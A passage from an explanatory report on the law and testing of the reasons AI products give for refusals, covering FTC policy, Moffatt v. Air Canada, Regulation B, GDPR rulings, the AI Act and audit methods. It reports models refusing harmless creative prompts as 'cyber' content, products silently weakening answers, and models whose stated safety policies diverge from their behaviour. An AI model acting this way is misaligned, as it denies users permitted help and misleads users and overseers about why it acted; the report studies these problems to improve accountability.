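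The closest thing to guidance is a policy statement that the FTC (2026) proposed on 1 July. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), it concerns companies that steer an AI system's output towards undisclosed objectives and away from what users request or reasonably expect. The FTC considers that such steering may deceive consumers even when a company does it to comply with a state law.

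The proposal's text, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also suggests that a company may be able to avoid deception by making truthful statements about its model's aims. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* adds that the company would have to make these disclosures repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. The system-card passage on Fable 5's hidden limits would probably not meet that standard. An ordinary block carries less legal risk because the user can see it.

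It is uncertain whether the FTC would apply the statement to safety filters. President Trump ordered the agency to write it to challenge state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", and the proposal lists ideological agendas among the objectives it covers. State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt it, calling the idea that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable a "flawed premise". The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued that it would violate the First Amendment and exceed the agency's powers. The statement was still a proposal when comments closed on 31 July.

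### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

An operator may be held responsible for a false reason even if it argues that the model wrote it. Air Canada made a similar argument before a Canadian small-claims tribunal and lost.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes how Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

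Moffatt had to establish five things:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada was negligent in making it.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

The tribunal accepted all five. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

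The airline's correct page was not a valid defense either, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. By the same reasoning, an operator could not excuse an inaccurate refusal such as "I can't help with harmful activities" by pointing to a help page that explains its filters accurately.

A false refusal could satisfy the same five conditions. If the chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt "I can't accept bereavement claims", and Moffatt had missed a real deadline as a result, the loss would have been the value of the claim. Most refusals cause no such loss. The engineer may have wasted an hour arguing with the assistant, but she would struggle to put a dollar value on that hour.

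The decision has limited weight because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. It also doesn't settle how an operator and a provider should share the cost when the provider's classifier supplied the false reason. Nobody argued that point, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. This may not matter to the customer, because the company whose website displayed the statement had to pay.

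### One loan, refused in several ways

In the United States, lenders have a duty to give reasons as well as a duty not to mislead. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, states that when several components took part in the decision, the reasons "must come from the component of the system that the applicant failed".

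Suppose a man applies for a car loan. The lender's software first checks for facts that lead to automatic denial. A scorecard then adds up points, and the lender refuses applications that score below 180. A loan officer reviews the rest, including those in a "gray band" from 180 to 199, which the scorecard neither passes nor fails.

| What happened | Reasons the lender must give | An inaccurate reason |
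|---|---|---|
| The software found that he had defaulted on an earlier loan from this lender | The earlier default | "Your score was too low", since the scorecard never ran |
| He scored 170 | The main factors that the scorecard counted against him | "Irregular income", which the scorecard doesn't measure |
| He scored 210, but the officer refused the loan because his income was irregular | Irregular income | "Length of residence", which the officer did not consider |
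| He scored 190, and the officer then refused the loan because his income was irregular | The main scorecard factors and irregular income | Irregular income alone |

The same rules apply if the officer reviews the application before the scorecard runs. In the third case, the officer may consider something the scorecard also measured, such as the applicant's debts. The reason must still come from the officer's review, because that is where the application failed.

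The engineer's refusal resembles the second case. The input classifier blocked her log, so under a rule like this the reason would have to come from the classifier, and the core model's assessment of harm would be irrelevant. A system that sends uncertain requests from a fast classifier to a slower one also has a gray band. If the slower classifier blocked such a request, the notice would have to cover both classifiers.

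The gray-band rule gives a different result from the removal test. The officer refused the loan over irregular income at 210 points as well as at 190, so a higher score would not have got the applicant his loan, and the removal test would identify only the officer's objection as the reason for the refusal. Regulation B also requires the scorecard's reasons, which gives the applicant a fuller list of what weakened his application. An operator that copied the rule should word its message carefully, because "both checks blocked this" would be false if the first check was only uncertain.

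Under the interpretation, a lender that has enough information to decide on an incomplete application also can't refuse the loan and give incompleteness as the reason. An AI product similarly misstates the reason for a refusal if it displays "something went wrong" after a classifier has blocked a request.

These rules can apply to a chatbot only when it takes part in a credit decision. A chatbot that says "I can't discuss loans" has not denied anyone credit. But if a bank's assistant evaluates a customer's record and tells her the bank would not approve a mortgage because of her bankruptcy, then under the interpretation, the exchange counts as a denial of credit, and the bank must give her a notice.

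### Choosing the main factors

When an application fails the scorecard, the lender has to decide which factors were the principal reasons. The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons to give, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen average. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

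The figures below are invented. The scorecard's pass mark is 200, and the applicant scored 170.

| Factor | His points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 5 | 95 | 25 |
| Debts relative to income | 45 | 60 | 15 | 65 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 30 | 10 | 32 | 12 |
| Age of automobile | 35 | 37 | 2 | 38 | 3 |
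| Total | 170 | 202 | 32 | 230 | 60 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces debts and length of residence, while the second produces payment history and debts. Both answers comply with the regulation. A combined score can therefore have more than one accurate explanation, but the lender should choose its method before it sees the result. Otherwise it could pick whichever reasons are less embarrassing.

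Neither method tests whether a factor changed the outcome. Raising the applicant's debt score to the first average would bring his total to 185, so the scorecard would no longer refuse him. But 185 is in the gray band, where the loan officer could still turn him down. A lender that reported only "your debts" could therefore lead him to expect a loan once he reduced them.

The interpretation also lets a lender choose its own words for a refusal, so an operator following it could use "I" in refusal messages. The lender must name a factor, such as "length of residence", but need not explain how it counted against the applicant. By that standard, "possible cyberattack content" would be specific enough for the engineer, but the Digital Services Act also requires an explanation of the ground.

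A lender must disclose the actual factor behind its decision even if the applicant cannot see how that factor relates to creditworthiness. Under the same rule, a product whose weapons filter reacts to encoded text would have to mention the encoded text when that is known to be the cause. It could not say "weapons" just because that sounds more sensible.

Under section 1002.9(b)(2), quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, a lender's explanation is too vague if it says that the refusal was due to "internal standards or policies" or that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. The equivalents in an AI product are "This violates our policy" and "our filter scored your message too high."

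Telling an applicant that the lender used a credit report does not explain what in the report led to the refusal. The lender also cannot just pass on the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. Similarly, an operator that writes "our provider's safety system flagged this" identifies where the flag came from but does not give the reason for it.

Regulation B also allows a third party to send the notice. If the notice covers several lenders and gives their reasons, it must show which reasons belong to which lender. A lender is not liable for the third party's mistake if the lender supplied accurate information in time and has reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes. AI providers and operators have no equivalent rule, but their contracts could require the provider to supply the category accurately and make the operator responsible for what it displays.

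### The circulars that no longer stand

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

Their withdrawal did not remove the duty. The bureau withdrew 67 documents, mainly because it had decided generally not to issue guidance. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), from the consumer-law centre NCLC, notes that the bureau did not question their content. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not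 enforce or rely on the documents.

The regulation and its official interpretation still require reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". That wording rules out choosing a convenient but false reason from a list, and it contains no exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have an explicit statement from the bureau that it reads the rule this way for AI.

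The bureau amended Regulation B twice in 2026, but neither amendment appears to change the notice of reasons. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the April rule ended liability for policies that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, and changed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special lending programmes. The audit office of the US Congress gives the rule's effective date as 21 July (GAO, 2026). The May amendment removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, so the bureau will have less information to check those reasons in bulk.

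### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over certain automated decisions in any field. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can ask the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use her data) for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

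In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a credit score that one company calculated and another acted on. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, claiming trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

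The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information.

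Like the bank, many operators can't say what raised the score of a provider's classifier. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that a provider can't always avoid explaining a score by saying that the operator made the final decision. But the comparison is limited because SCHUFA was a controller in its own right, while an AI provider may be processing data only on the operator's instructions. The ruling also concerned a score about a person, which is closer to an account's risk rating than to a score for one message.

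A second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), explains what the person must receive. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. But Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information, including a score, that indicated very good credit. It also said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

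CK's case resembles the problem of a stated reason that differs from the real one. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". If the real assessment differed from the one she had been shown, the company had to explain how it had reached the real result. A core model's plausible guess about why a filter stopped a request would fail this standard because it doesn't describe a procedure the system applied.

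The explanation must also be concise and understandable. An expert in the Austrian case had proposed giving CK the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since most people could not understand them. The company must still give an explanation, even if the process is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

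That is a removal test applied to personal data. For the car loan, the explanation might be "You would have passed the scorecard if your monthly debt payments had been €200 lower." Regulation B requires less detail, so an American lender could write only "debts relative to income."

The same information about a safety filter could help an attacker. The ruling's treatment of trade secrets suggests how a court might handle this conflict. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh each case. A provider therefore can't refuse every explanation just by calling its classifier confidential.

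Article 22 would probably not cover the refusal the engineer received. The decision to stop her message was automated, but losing one answer is much less serious than being refused a loan. Article 22 could cover an automated account ban if it affected a freelancer who depends on the service for her income. CK's case shows that the sum involved can be small, although the CJEU was not asked how serious an effect has to be.

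### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply even when a person made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

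Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with most rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for systems used in fields such as employment, education and credit. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

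It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties. The Act could be read to mean that the right already exists, or that it can't operate until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. A lender should be ready by December 2027 at the latest, and would be safer preparing now.

An ordinary support assistant is not a high-risk system, so Article 86 would not help the engineer. The Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system does apply to such assistants, and AKOS notes that the delay does not affect this duty. But a company can meet it without giving a reason for a refusal.

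### What each kind of refusal requires

When a chatbot issues an ordinary refusal, the company's only duty is usually not to mislead the user. It can often choose not to give a reason, but any reason it gives must not be deceptive. Whether the company has stronger duties depends on what the person has lost because of the refusal.

| Kind of refusal | Law that applies | What the company must tell the person |
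|---|---|---|
| A chatbot declines a consumer's request | Bans on misleading practices | Usually no reason, but anything it does say must not mislead |
| A chatbot wrongly denies that a customer has a right, such as a refund | The same bans, and negligent misrepresentation | The correct position, or the company may have to pay for the loss |
| A service secretly gives weaker answers | The same bans, especially on omissions | That a limit applies, if this would affect what a consumer buys or keeps |
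| An EU hosting service removes content or suspends an account over its content | Digital Services Act | A statement of reasons |
| A US lender refuses credit | Regulation B | The principal reasons, from the component that the applicant failed, or notice of the right to ask for them |
| A fully automated decision seriously affects someone in the EU | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied |
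| An organisation in the EU uses a high-risk AI system to make such a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision, from December 2027 at the latest |

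## Testing whether the stated reasons are accurate

A company that must not mislead the people it refuses needs to know how often its refusal messages mislead them. It can find out by deliberately triggering each component, checking a sample of real refusals, and asking users what they think stopped them, and it can repeat these tests whenever the system changes.

### Triggering each component on purpose

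For an ordinary refusal, the operator has only the decision record to show why the request stopped. In a deliberate test, it knows the cause because it arranged the cause, so it can check the record as well as the message. The software company with the support assistant could run these tests:

| Component | Harmless test | Cause that the message should give |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Ask for restricted help from a test account without that access | The account's access |
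| Input classifier | Lower the threshold in a test environment and send an old sample log | A filter that acted before the assistant received the message |
| Operator's rule | Ask about another company's product | The company's limit on topics |
| Core model | Resend a harmless request that the model has refused before | The assistant declined, with the reason it gave |
| Output filter | Ask the assistant to repeat an invented name and phone number | A filter that withheld a finished answer |
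| Fallback | Repeat the input classifier test with fallback switched on | A filter's flag, with the name of the model that answered |
| Technical fault | Disconnect a check that the product needs before it can answer | A fault, with no judgement on the content |

Each test gives the company three components to compare: the one the tester triggered, the one named in the record, and the one named in the message. If the record is wrong, the company has to repair its logging first, because it can't check messages against a faulty record. If only the message is wrong, the mistake is in the template or in the code that selects it.

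Past false positives make good test inputs because an operator who keeps them can trigger the filter without writing anything dangerous. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools on designing interactive stories, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content". The label stayed the same over several attempts.

When the core model writes the refusal, testers can use the record to confirm which component acted, but not whether the model's reason is true. To test the reason, the company can adapt the method that Rastogi used on quiz answers. Suppose the assistant declines to explain a log because it "contains working attack commands". The tester removes the commands and asks again, then restores them, removes harmless lines of the same length, and asks once more. If the assistant answers only when the commands are gone, the test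 supports its reason. If it answers after either change, the reason may have had little to do with the refusal.

Each version needs several runs when the model's temperature is above zero. *The Instability of Safety* found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the result from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. It recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more above that. Those figures come from a small model and only cover whether it refused, so stated reasons may vary more.

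### Sampling real refusals

Deliberate tests cover only the situations the testers thought of, so the company also draws 400 refusals at random from its decision records to check whether the messages are accurate in ordinary use. It should take at most one refusal from each account, because a program that retries the same blocked request 50 times could otherwise add many copies of one case to the sample.

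A coder who has not seen the records then reads each message and notes which component, according to the message, caused the refusal. The company adds the actual reason only after this step, because a coder who already knew that an account check had caused the refusal might read "we can't process this" as a reference to the account, although a user would not.

The figures in this table are invented. Each row is an operative reason, and the middle columns count the reasons users were given.

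| What stopped the request | "Input filter" | "Assistant" | "Output filter" | "Operator's rule" | "Account" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier (240) | 232 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| Core model (80) | 3 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| Output filter (23) | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 87% |
| Operator's rule (12) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 75% |
| Account check (45) | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4% |

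Of the 400 messages, 340 (85%) match the record. Most of the errors come from the account check, whose refusals give the wrong reason 43 times out of 45. Those 43 users are told that a filter blocked their text, and will probably waste time rewording it. All 43 errors are in one column of the table, which suggests that the code selects the input filter's template when the account check has refused a request. Fixing that fault would raise the overall figure to about 96%.

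The table compares only components. A message can name the right filter and still accuse the user, exaggerate the filter's certainty or describe a single block as a standing rule. The coder should therefore mark the stated reason's ground, strength, scope and implications separately.

Fallbacks need their own sample. A search for refusals will miss them because the user still receives an answer, so the company has to search for responses from a model other than the one the user selected.

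### How precise the figures are

A sample of 400 gives an estimate, not the exact rate. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct messages and n is the size of the sample. With p = 0.85 and n = 400, the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 81.5% and 88.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many refusals.

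The operator's rule accounts for only 12 of the 400 refusals. Nine correct messages out of 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 91% (using the Wilson interval, which suits small samples), so the company can't tell whether the rule's message is usually right or wrong about half the time. Since the rule causes 3% of refusals, a random sample would need about 3,300 refusals to include 100 from the rule. Triggering the rule 100 times on purpose would take much less work.

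If 100 messages in a row are correct, the company can rule out error rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. With a true error rate of 3%, a run of 100 without an error would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). After 12 correct messages, the company could rule out only rates above about 22%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300.

This calculation assumes that each of the 100 tests is a separate chance to find an error. If the product shows a fixed template and the tester sends the same question 100 times from the same browser, the tester has checked only one case. The tests should vary as real use does, including in the language, the device, the position in the conversation, and whether the answer had begun to appear before the refusal.

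Another option is to sample real refusals separately for each component. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) used this approach to check an automatic refusal detector. A simple random sample would have contained too few refusals, so human reviewers examined 504 responses, half of them predicted refusals and half predicted non-refusals. The company could similarly draw 80 refusals from each of its five components. It would then need to weight the results by each component's share of all refusals. A plain average of the five rates in the table would be 72%, which is 13 points too low.

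### Asking users what they think stopped them

A message can fully match the record and still leave its reader with a false belief. For example, a user may take "safeguards" to mean the assistant's own judgement, as one news report on Fable 5 seemed to. The company can discover such misunderstandings only by asking users what they took the message to mean.

Testers should ask an open question soon after the refusal, "What do you think stopped your message?" A list of options would suggest a filter to people who had never considered one. A second question, "What would you do next?", helps testers see whether a misunderstanding matters. Someone who blames the assistant but plans to report a false positive will still take the right next step.

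Suppose 60 of 200 users who read an accurate message answer that the assistant decided to refuse them. That share, 30% give or take about 6 points, is a reason to rewrite the message. The company can then randomly assign users to see the old or new version. If the share falls to 20% among 200 readers of the new version, the improvement is 10 points, give or take 8, so it is probably real but could be small.

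Open questions also work when users report their experiences later. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support, 13 of whom had received a refusal. The researchers asked them to describe the context, their intention, the reply and their reaction. Comparing a user's intention with the operative reason can show an operator where a filter has misidentified the user's purpose. However, people who answer such surveys may be unusually annoyed, so the proportions may not represent all users.

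Satisfaction ratings can't replace these questions. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 18 questions with prepared answers to 599 people. Some answers were correct, some were false, and in most groups two or four were refusals. Adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two of them. The increase was smaller and not statistically significant when there were four.

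The reasons given in that experiment were that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. The researchers had written them in advance and rotated them across the questions, so no system had searched for anything. Satisfaction still rose, so high ratings are not evidence that a reason is true.

### Repeating the tests

The company should repeat the deliberate tests after every change to a model, classifier, rule or message template. A new classifier may return a category that has no template, and a new fallback model may make an old notice false. Using the same test inputs each time lets the company see which messages changed.

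Testing also needs a regular schedule because some changes happen without the operator's knowledge. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that one model's moderation of a single category varied over time. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of how chatbots handle election questions, discovered a change to Microsoft's Copilot by chance. Copilot's moderation had become more consistent across languages, but its overall rate had dropped to roughly 30% in all four languages the researchers tested. Neither paper examined stated reasons, but a message written for one pattern of refusals can become inaccurate when the pattern changes.

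A small difference between two rounds of sampling may be due to chance. If the share of correct messages rises from 85% to 88% between two samples of 400, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.7 points, which is larger than the 3-point rise. Deliberate tests are better at detecting the effect of a particular change because they use the same inputs each time.

### How reliable automatic measurement is

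Reading 400 messages takes a person perhaps a day or two. An operator who wants to check every refusal will have to automate the work, and the simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Researchers have often compared this method with human labels, and the results vary widely.

In *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), phrase matching found only 36% of the refusals in a reasoning model's responses to 50 prompts, while a guard model (a language model trained to classify content) found 84%. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) sampled responses from 32 models, and phrase matching missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Campbell and colleagues found that phrase matching counted too many refusals. It agreed with the majority of three human labellers 80% of the time, but it classed half of the responses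 as refusals, compared with 35% for the humans. In *DDOR* (2026), a small guard model matched human labels on 394 of 400 responses.

The table restates these results as counts, some of which follow from the published percentages.

| Test | Method | Refusals found | Other responses wrongly counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Phrases | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Yang and colleagues | Guard model | 21 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
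| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | Phrases | 53 of 94 | 4 of 106 |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | Model trained to detect refusals | 87 of 94 | 13 of 106 |
| Campbell and colleagues | Phrases | 65 of 70 | 35 of 130 |
| *DDOR* | Guard model | 194 of 194 | 6 of 206 |

No method of detecting refusals has a fixed error rate, so an operator can't assume that a rate measured elsewhere applies to their own system. Phrase matching can miss most refusals or wrongly flag many other responses, depending on the phrase list and how the model writes, though in *Dialect vs Demographics* it made almost no mistakes. The position of the phrase matters too. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), all 54 responses that began with a listed phrase were refusals, but four of the 13 in which the phrase appeared later were substantive answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that detectors trained on general data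 may not recognise how a particular application refuses.

Missing some refusals can bias the sample as well as shrink it. Phrase matching finds refusals written in stock language, and these may give different reasons from the indirect ones it misses. An accuracy figure based on them would describe only part of the product's refusals. An operator with good decision records needs text detection only for refusals that the core model writes.

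Finding a refusal is also easier than judging its reason. An operator could use a language model as a judge to determine which component a message identifies as the cause, but would first need to check its answers to that question against human labels. The judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) agreed closely with two human reviewers on whether a model had helped, deflected or refused, scoring 0.89 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On its finer labels, for engagement and harm, it scored only between 0.50 and 0.59 because it applied both labels too often. Similarly, a judge that can recognise an ethical reason may still fail to tell which component a message identifies as the cause.

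A judge's errors can greatly distort the result. Suppose it marks one in ten correct messages as wrong and one in ten wrong messages as correct. A product whose messages were right about 94% of the time would then appear to be right 85% of the time. In a sample of 400 refusals, the judge would report about 60 mismatches, and about 37 of those would be its own mistakes. To catch these errors, a person should reread every reported mismatch and a random selection of the reported matches.

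Simple text rules need the same checks. When Rastogi compared such rules with the responses they were meant to parse, he found eight defects. One rule was meant to identify the option a model had chosen, but in 17.1% of the responses he could check, it returned an option that the model had just rejected. If uncorrected, this defect would have produced six statistically significant results instead of four.

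### Failures to look for

Some failures leave signs that an operator can find before it has finished a full test.

| Failure | Sign | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| One message for every cause | Nearly all messages fall in one column of the table of stated reasons | Trigger two different components and compare the messages |
| A reason that changes when the user repeats the question | Users quote different reasons for the same request | Compare the decision records of the attempts |
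| A moral reason for a commercial rule | Words such as "harmful" in refusals that the record attributes to a contract or topic rule | Search the messages for each operative reason |
| No notice after a fallback | The answering model differs from the selected one, but the screen shows no notice | Trigger a fallback, then ask a harmless follow-up question |
| The same wrong category every time | Harmless requests keep getting a label that does not fit them | Have a person compare the requests with the category |

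The stated reason for a refusal can change and still be accurate. If the input classifier blocks the engineer's log on Monday and an account check blocks it on Tuesday, the reason should change. If the reason changes but the records show that the same component blocked the log both times, the explanation was probably improvised. A consistent reason can also be inaccurate, as when harmless creative prompts were repeatedly labeled "cyber".

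Giving users a moral reason for a commercial rule may affect them beyond that conversation. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) asked people which kinds of request chatbots should refuse. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in their judgements, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. The study covered safety topics, not commercial rules, but it suggests that people who are told a request is harmful may come to believe it, even if the company's real objection was contractual.

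Testers can use complaints to decide which cases to check. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes users of OpenAI's video service Sora who wrote that "AI allowed this yesterday but not today" and that videos disappeared without explanation. Either complaint could come from a changed filter, a random difference between runs or a missing notice, and testers would need the decision record to tell which. Users also tend not to complain about false reasons they find convincing.

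### Published audits

No research paper appears to have compared the reasons AI products give for individual refusals with what caused those refusals. Companies may have done this privately or published results elsewhere. Audits of the EU's moderation database come fairly close, but they cover restrictions on posts and accounts rather than AI refusals.

The closest study of language models, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026), concerns general rules. Mittal asked four models to describe their safety policies in 45 categories of harm, then tested whether their behaviour matched. The average match across categories was 80% for o4-mini, 54.5% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 24.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most violations occurred when a model's stated policy was to refuse every request of some kind, but it complied with one. The score for o4-mini excludes the 29% of categories for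 which it gave no testable policy.

All four models are old, and the method probably exaggerates the gap. Mittal counted a substantive reply as compliance if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases, so an indirect refusal would have counted as a broken rule. The study gives some reason to distrust a model that answers "Why did you refuse?" by citing its policy. It doesn't show how often the reason given for a single refusal is false, because Mittal never asked the models to explain individual refusals.

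Other researchers have separated refusals by component without checking the stated reasons. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts refusals into error messages, canned replies and model-generated replies, and assumes that the first two come from moderation rules outside the model. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, counts content blocks separately from connection failures, which a plain count of missing answers would have combined. A filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1, but the model scored at least 0.91 on the 14 that it answered. Kimi K3 left 157 attempts unanswered, all because of connection failures.

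Outside auditors are at a disadvantage because the decision records belong to the companies. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* describes independent scrutiny of chatbot moderation as nearly impossible under current limits on access to data. Auditors could still carry out many of the deliberate tests. They can create a restriction on their own account, and with developer access they can set a topic rule or switch on a fallback. They would then know the cause of a refusal without seeing the company's records, and could publish how often the product's message gives the correct cause.
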